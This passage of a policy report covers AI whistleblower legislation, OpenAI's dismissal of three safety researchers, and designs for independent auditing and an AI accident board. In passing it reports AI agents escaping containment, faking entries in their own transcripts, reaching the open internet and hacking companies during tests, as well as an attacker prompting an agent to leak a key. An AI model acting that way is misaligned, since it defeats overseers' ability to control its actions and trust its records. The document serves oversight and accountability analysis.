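Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger from AI, even if nobody has broken the law. They could report it to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The company couldn't use a contract to take these rights away.

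The Senate referred the bill to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. The table gives their main proposals.

| Issue | The bill as introduced | Proposed change |
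|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Doesn't clearly cover them | Cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| Dangers that aren't illegal | The company must also have failed "to appropriately respond" | Remove this condition |
| Violations of state law | Not covered | Cover state AI laws, such as SB 53 |
| Confidentiality agreements | Unenforceable against a protected report | Ban terms that discourage people from reporting |
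| Equity | Not mentioned | Include it in back pay |
| Proof of retaliation | Employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment | Presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days |
| Immigration status | Not mentioned | Forbid visa retaliation and let the employee stay while the case continues |
| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protect it if other channels fail or the danger is imminent |
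| Fines | None | Up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue |

Extending whistleblower protection to evaluators would probably improve outside scrutiny the most. An embedded evaluator who found an email about a skipped test could then take it to a regulator with some legal protection. The condition about an appropriate response makes sense if it gives companies a chance to fix problems first. But a company could call almost any response appropriate, and the employee might have to go to court to find out whether the law had protected them.

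### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, but gave few details.

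The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative and is openly critical of OpenAI. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

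In their letter later that month, the House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

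Disappearing messages can protect a sensitive conversation from hackers, but they make it hard to check afterwards whether anyone shared a secret. OpenAI had until November 13 to answer the lawmakers' 11 sets of questions. No reply appears to be public, and the available evidence can't show which side is right.

The researchers' safety work probably made them covered employees under SB 53, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, so it might not help them even if they were fired for sharing an important safety concern with one of these groups. The dismissals could also weaken access programmes, because evaluators depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

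### Why developers want confidentiality

OpenAI said it couldn't do its work without "a high degree of trust". A leak by an employee can damage trade secrets, security and customers' privacy as much as a leak by an evaluator. An employee who decides alone that something is safe to share may not know why a colleague considered it sensitive.

Confidentiality can help safety too. Engineers may be more willing to write down a worrying result or criticise a launch if they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper. If a company responds to leaks by keeping fewer records and telling fewer people about problems, auditors and courts will have less to examine.

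These reasons justify strict rules about model weights, training methods and customer data. They are weaker when an employee confidentially reports a broken safety promise to a regulator, which has no reason to share the company's secrets with competitors. They also don't explain why a company would need to stop former employees from criticising it in general terms.

### Turning a leak into evidence

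A watchdog that receives a leak first has to check that it is real. If an employee forwards a message in which a manager agrees to release a model before a required test, the watchdog can compare the message's date with the system card and the safety framework in force at the time. It can ask a second employee, preferably one who didn't hear the story from the first. It can also ask the company for its explanation, since the test may have taken place under another name or another team may have run it.

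Public evidence may confirm only part of an account. In late October, OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' warning that monitoring was inadequate, but it doesn't confirm how the executives responded. Confirming that would take another witness or a message written at the time.

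The watchdog also has to protect its source. A company can often identify a leaker by checking who opened a document, or by giving each reader a slightly different version. Publishing the underlying facts is safer than publishing the document, but even a fact can identify someone if only a few people knew it. Sources should avoid work devices, and the reported phone checks at OpenAI suggest that personal ones may not be safe either. The watchdog should record as little as possible about a source's identity from the start, because a court may demand its files, and destroying them once the watchdog expects a lawsuit can be illegal.

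Trade-secret law can apply to the watchdog as well as the source. A company can sue someone who obtains or publishes a secret while knowing the source had a duty to protect it, and the immunity for confidential reports to lawyers and officials doesn't cover sending the same file to a watchdog. A trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, so a training method is much more likely to qualify than the bare fact that a company skipped a test. A careful watchdog would get legal advice before accepting documents, avoid encouraging anyone to take them, and leave out technical details the public doesn't need.

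Journalists have some extra protection. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to let Apple force news websites to reveal who had leaked its plans for a product. A watchdog that regularly publishes news might be able to rely on this ruling, but one that mainly campaigns or files complaints would have a harder time.

Even an honest employee may have seen only a small part of what happened. Someone who warned a manager may not know that the manager passed the warning on, or that other staff investigated it and found nothing. People who leave in protest may also be more worried than equally well-informed colleagues who stayed. A watchdog can reduce these problems by separating what a source saw from what they heard or concluded. For example, others can check "I was told to release the model before the test finished" against dates and records, whereas "The company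 doesn't care about safety" is an opinion, even from someone who worked there for years.

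## How could outsiders get deep access without the developer controlling the findings?

Outsiders would depend less on leaks if they could examine a developer's models and records under rules the developer didn't control. Those rules have to keep the developer's secrets safe, which removes its best reason for controlling the findings. But the developer could still control them, so the rules also have to settle who chooses the examiner, who pays and who decides what is published.

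### Rooms and interfaces

One approach is to let outsiders examine confidential material in a controlled setting. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" often reads the confidential files on an isolated computer system and stays out of business decisions that the information could affect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work in a similar way, at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops.

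Lawsuits already give a company's opponents this kind of deep access, under a court's supervision. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on two virtual machines it hosted. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' search data from one of them. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper had requested. Even with a court supervising, a company that hosts the machines can damage the experts' work.

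Working in a room on site also helps only if outsiders can search the data themselves. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's offices but had to ask staff for data. They might have found the missing transcripts sooner if they had been allowed to search for them directly.

With a remote interface, testers don't have to travel. They ask for the activations in a particular layer, or upload examples for fine-tuning, and the developer's servers return the result without releasing the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service, already lets researchers remotely read and change activations in open models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

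In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out how much danger each kind of access adds. They wrote for a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The report uses the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues and rates seven types of access against risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords.

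Permission to change a model's internals received the highest risk rating, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries and evaluation results received the lowest overall, though someone can still use a model's answers to train a copy. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats are hypothetical. One of their real examples is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had worked through an interface, they would not have held the weights.

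The report recommends screening evaluators' staff, assessing an evaluator's security before it gets access, and issuing passwords that expire automatically. It makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the vetting. That could let a developer reject a critic as a security risk, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was genuine. An independent body could do the vetting instead.

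Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions. This could catch someone copying the model, but a developer that reviews the sessions learns what the evaluator suspects. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe, and the European Commission can already have logging switched off during its own evaluations. As a compromise, a neutral party could keep the logs sealed unless there are signs of theft.

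### Evaluators' own security

Developers have good reason to ask about an evaluator's security. METR (2026) reports that an attacker obtained its key for public models in March. A researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently turned off the login check. The attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal the key.

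Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing power and because it wasn't paying for the credits.

The May incident came closer to exposing secrets. METR accidentally opened a route to a database of unpublished test results while attackers were trying to break into its systems and phish its staff. Because of a separate mistake, the database included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the hole and reported it. METR saw no sign that the attackers had found it too. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

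METR is unusually well funded, so a small watchdog would probably find it harder to protect the same material. Giving outsiders access through secure rooms or software interfaces reduces this problem because more of the data stays with the developer.

Evaluators can endanger other people as well. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner for the tests in which Claude reached the open internet. In October, Willison (2026) highlighted a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test conducted by Irregular, which was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Accreditors should therefore check how safely evaluators run their tests.

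### Testing a claim without seeing the secret

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted and can confirm which program it ran. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The evaluator never gets the weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass because it never sees the questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the software group OpenMined had tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute by January 2026, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

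A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the data behind it. The developer would first publish a tamper-evident fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested. Later, the developer could prove that customers' answers came from a model with the same fingerprint, which would reveal any change made in the last weeks before release. Anyone could check the proof without the developer's permission.

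But the proof method wasn't yet efficient enough to use at scale. The developer would also choose which claims to prove, unless a regulator chose them. And a proof about a model can't show why a manager approved the model's release.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they might benefit if audits became more common.

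| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box queries, chain of thought, some documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
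| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, decision records, interviews across teams | The company's test results hold up, and staff followed the release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, any record | There were no secret training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
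| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident hardware, several audit teams, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They considered AAL-1 the best anyone had achieved by then and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR seems to have had some of the access AAL-2 calls for when it did embedded work at Anthropic later in 2026, but it answered particular questions rather than auditing the company's practices as a whole.

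An AAL-2 audit might have settled the dispute over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards, because an auditor with access to the release checklists and decision records could have said whether staff had assigned the tiers internally.

AAL-3 is much harder because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. The auditor can check this partly by tracking how the developer used its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can do 9 million chip-days of work in 90 days, and its records account for 8.8 million. A secret training run could have used at most 200,000 chip-days. If training a flagship model takes 2 million, the auditor can rule out a secret flagship, but not a small run that removes the safeguards from an existing model. The calculation depends on an accurate chip count and honest records of what the chips were doing.

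Companies may also refuse to hand something over. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count a refusal against a company that has no adequate reason for it, as financial auditors do. A developer would then gain less by keeping awkward records out of the audit.

An openly critical group probably couldn't lead an audit at AAL-2 or above, because the proposal reserves that role for accredited organisations. But the group's staff might join an audit as specialists, since people without accreditation could do limited technical work.

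### Who chooses, pays and edits

The Gujarat trial suggests that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the company being audited assigns them and pays them from a common pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes a similar pool, the AI Assessment Fund, which frontier developers would jointly fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the initial money.

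Even a $1 million audit is a small expense for a large frontier developer, so who controls the money matters more than the amount. The Forum belongs to the developers, so if it also picked the evaluators, a group that embarrassed one company could lose work at all of them. A board the developers didn't control could make grants to openly critical groups or assign evaluators at random.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. They have a strong reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when an audit misses a danger. But some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to pay for an audit of it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence about which works best.

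METR takes no fee, and its main problem is the fear of losing access, which pooled money wouldn't solve. A fixed appointment of perhaps three years could help, if the developer needed an outside body's agreement to end it early. With such an appointment, the Hugging Face investigators might have worried less about discouraging future invitations. Evaluators might grow too friendly with people they saw every day, so the developer shouldn't decide whether to renew the appointment.

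Evaluators may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Because strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people, Brundage and colleagues would let the developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

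Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. For example, the developer could be required to explain what harm publishing each disputed passage would do, and an arbiter who had read the full text could decide whether to publish the passage, paraphrase it or cut it. In the Hugging Face case, an arbiter might have restored some of the extracts from the agents' reasoning that OpenAI cut, if they revealed nothing about how it trains its models.

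Arbitration might have changed less in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because the evidence about faster research could help competitors. Arbitration would also take time and reveal the secrets to one more person. But an arbiter could be useful to critics who have no access, if laws such as SB 53 let them challenge the redactions in published safety frameworks.

Publishing the terms of access would be much easier. AEF-1, a standard backed by a group of evaluators that includes METR, covers disclosing who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends being as transparent as possible by default. If Anthropic and METR had published their contract at the start, readers would have known before the October review came out that Anthropic had the right to veto it.

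Even with all these protections, a watchdog that accepted confidential information would give up some freedom to comment publicly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information. It warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret. A group that criticises developers every week would find these rules hard to follow.

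### An accident board for AI

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides what to investigate. It is an independent federal agency that does not write aviation rules or punish anyone. Its investigators can inspect the wreckage, take the flight recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses.

The NTSB still needs the companies' help, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, so it makes the companies "parties" to the investigation. Parties supply experts and can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis, and parties can't release information without its permission. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight, because Boeing had shared unpublished details with journalists.

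The NTSB also decides what to publish. It normally puts factual reports and interviews in a public file and later publishes its view of the probable cause. It can reveal a trade secret to protect health and safety, usually after letting the company comment, but the company can't veto publication.

A group of critics probably couldn't take part in such an investigation, because the NTSB chooses parties for their technical knowledge and excludes people who represent claimants. But the group could read and quote the public file without signing anything. It couldn't use the NTSB's final report as evidence in a suit for damages, because federal law prohibits that.

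In the Hugging Face case, a board with similar powers could have started with the warning signs in May. It could have made OpenAI keep the main model available for tests under tight security, and decided for itself which of the agents' words to publish. Members of Congress have struggled to get the same evidence by letter. US Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had answered a request for its logs by pointing to public material, including METR and Redwood's report, instead of releasing the logs. A company can thus point to a limited voluntary investigation instead of handing over its records.

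The NTSB can easily learn of a plane crash, but an AI board might not learn that a developer's agents had escaped unless the developer reported it. The law would therefore have to require developers to report near misses, including those that hurt nobody. Developers would also need the equivalent of a flight recorder, a log of their agents' behaviour that the agents couldn't alter. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

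Investigators can't use legal powers to get records that nobody made. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB wanted the paperwork for the panel's removal at Boeing's factory, and Boeing said it believed none existed. An AI board would need rules on which records developers must keep before an accident happens.

### Objections

An accrediting body could fall under the influence of the companies or auditors it oversees. Brundage and colleagues want a body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of US financial auditors. The new body would repeat some audits to check them and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To keep it independent, they suggest several sources of funding, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and appointments by more than one government.

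Their model has had problems. In 2018 US prosecutors charged former employees of the accounting board and partners at the audit firm KPMG over leaked lists of audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired some of those employees.

A government could also use accreditation to exclude critics or reward friendly firms. One House bill, described in *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors. The department's AI testing centre already faces doubts about its independence. Rules could reduce this risk by requiring the accrediting body to judge groups on their skill and security, and forbidding it to reject them for their opinions.

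Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation in January 2026. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for AI audits. Academics with extra training could fill some of the gap. If the law required thorough audits before there were enough auditors, companies would probably get quick, shallow ones.

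Auditors also risk being sued, for example by a developer whose shares fell after a bad report. An auditor with a few dozen staff could avoid the riskiest companies for that reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable if the AI causes harm.

Developers will also object to the delay, since an audit that takes months could hold up a release or describe a model that has already been replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. If the company made an important change, the old conclusion would lapse until someone rechecked it.
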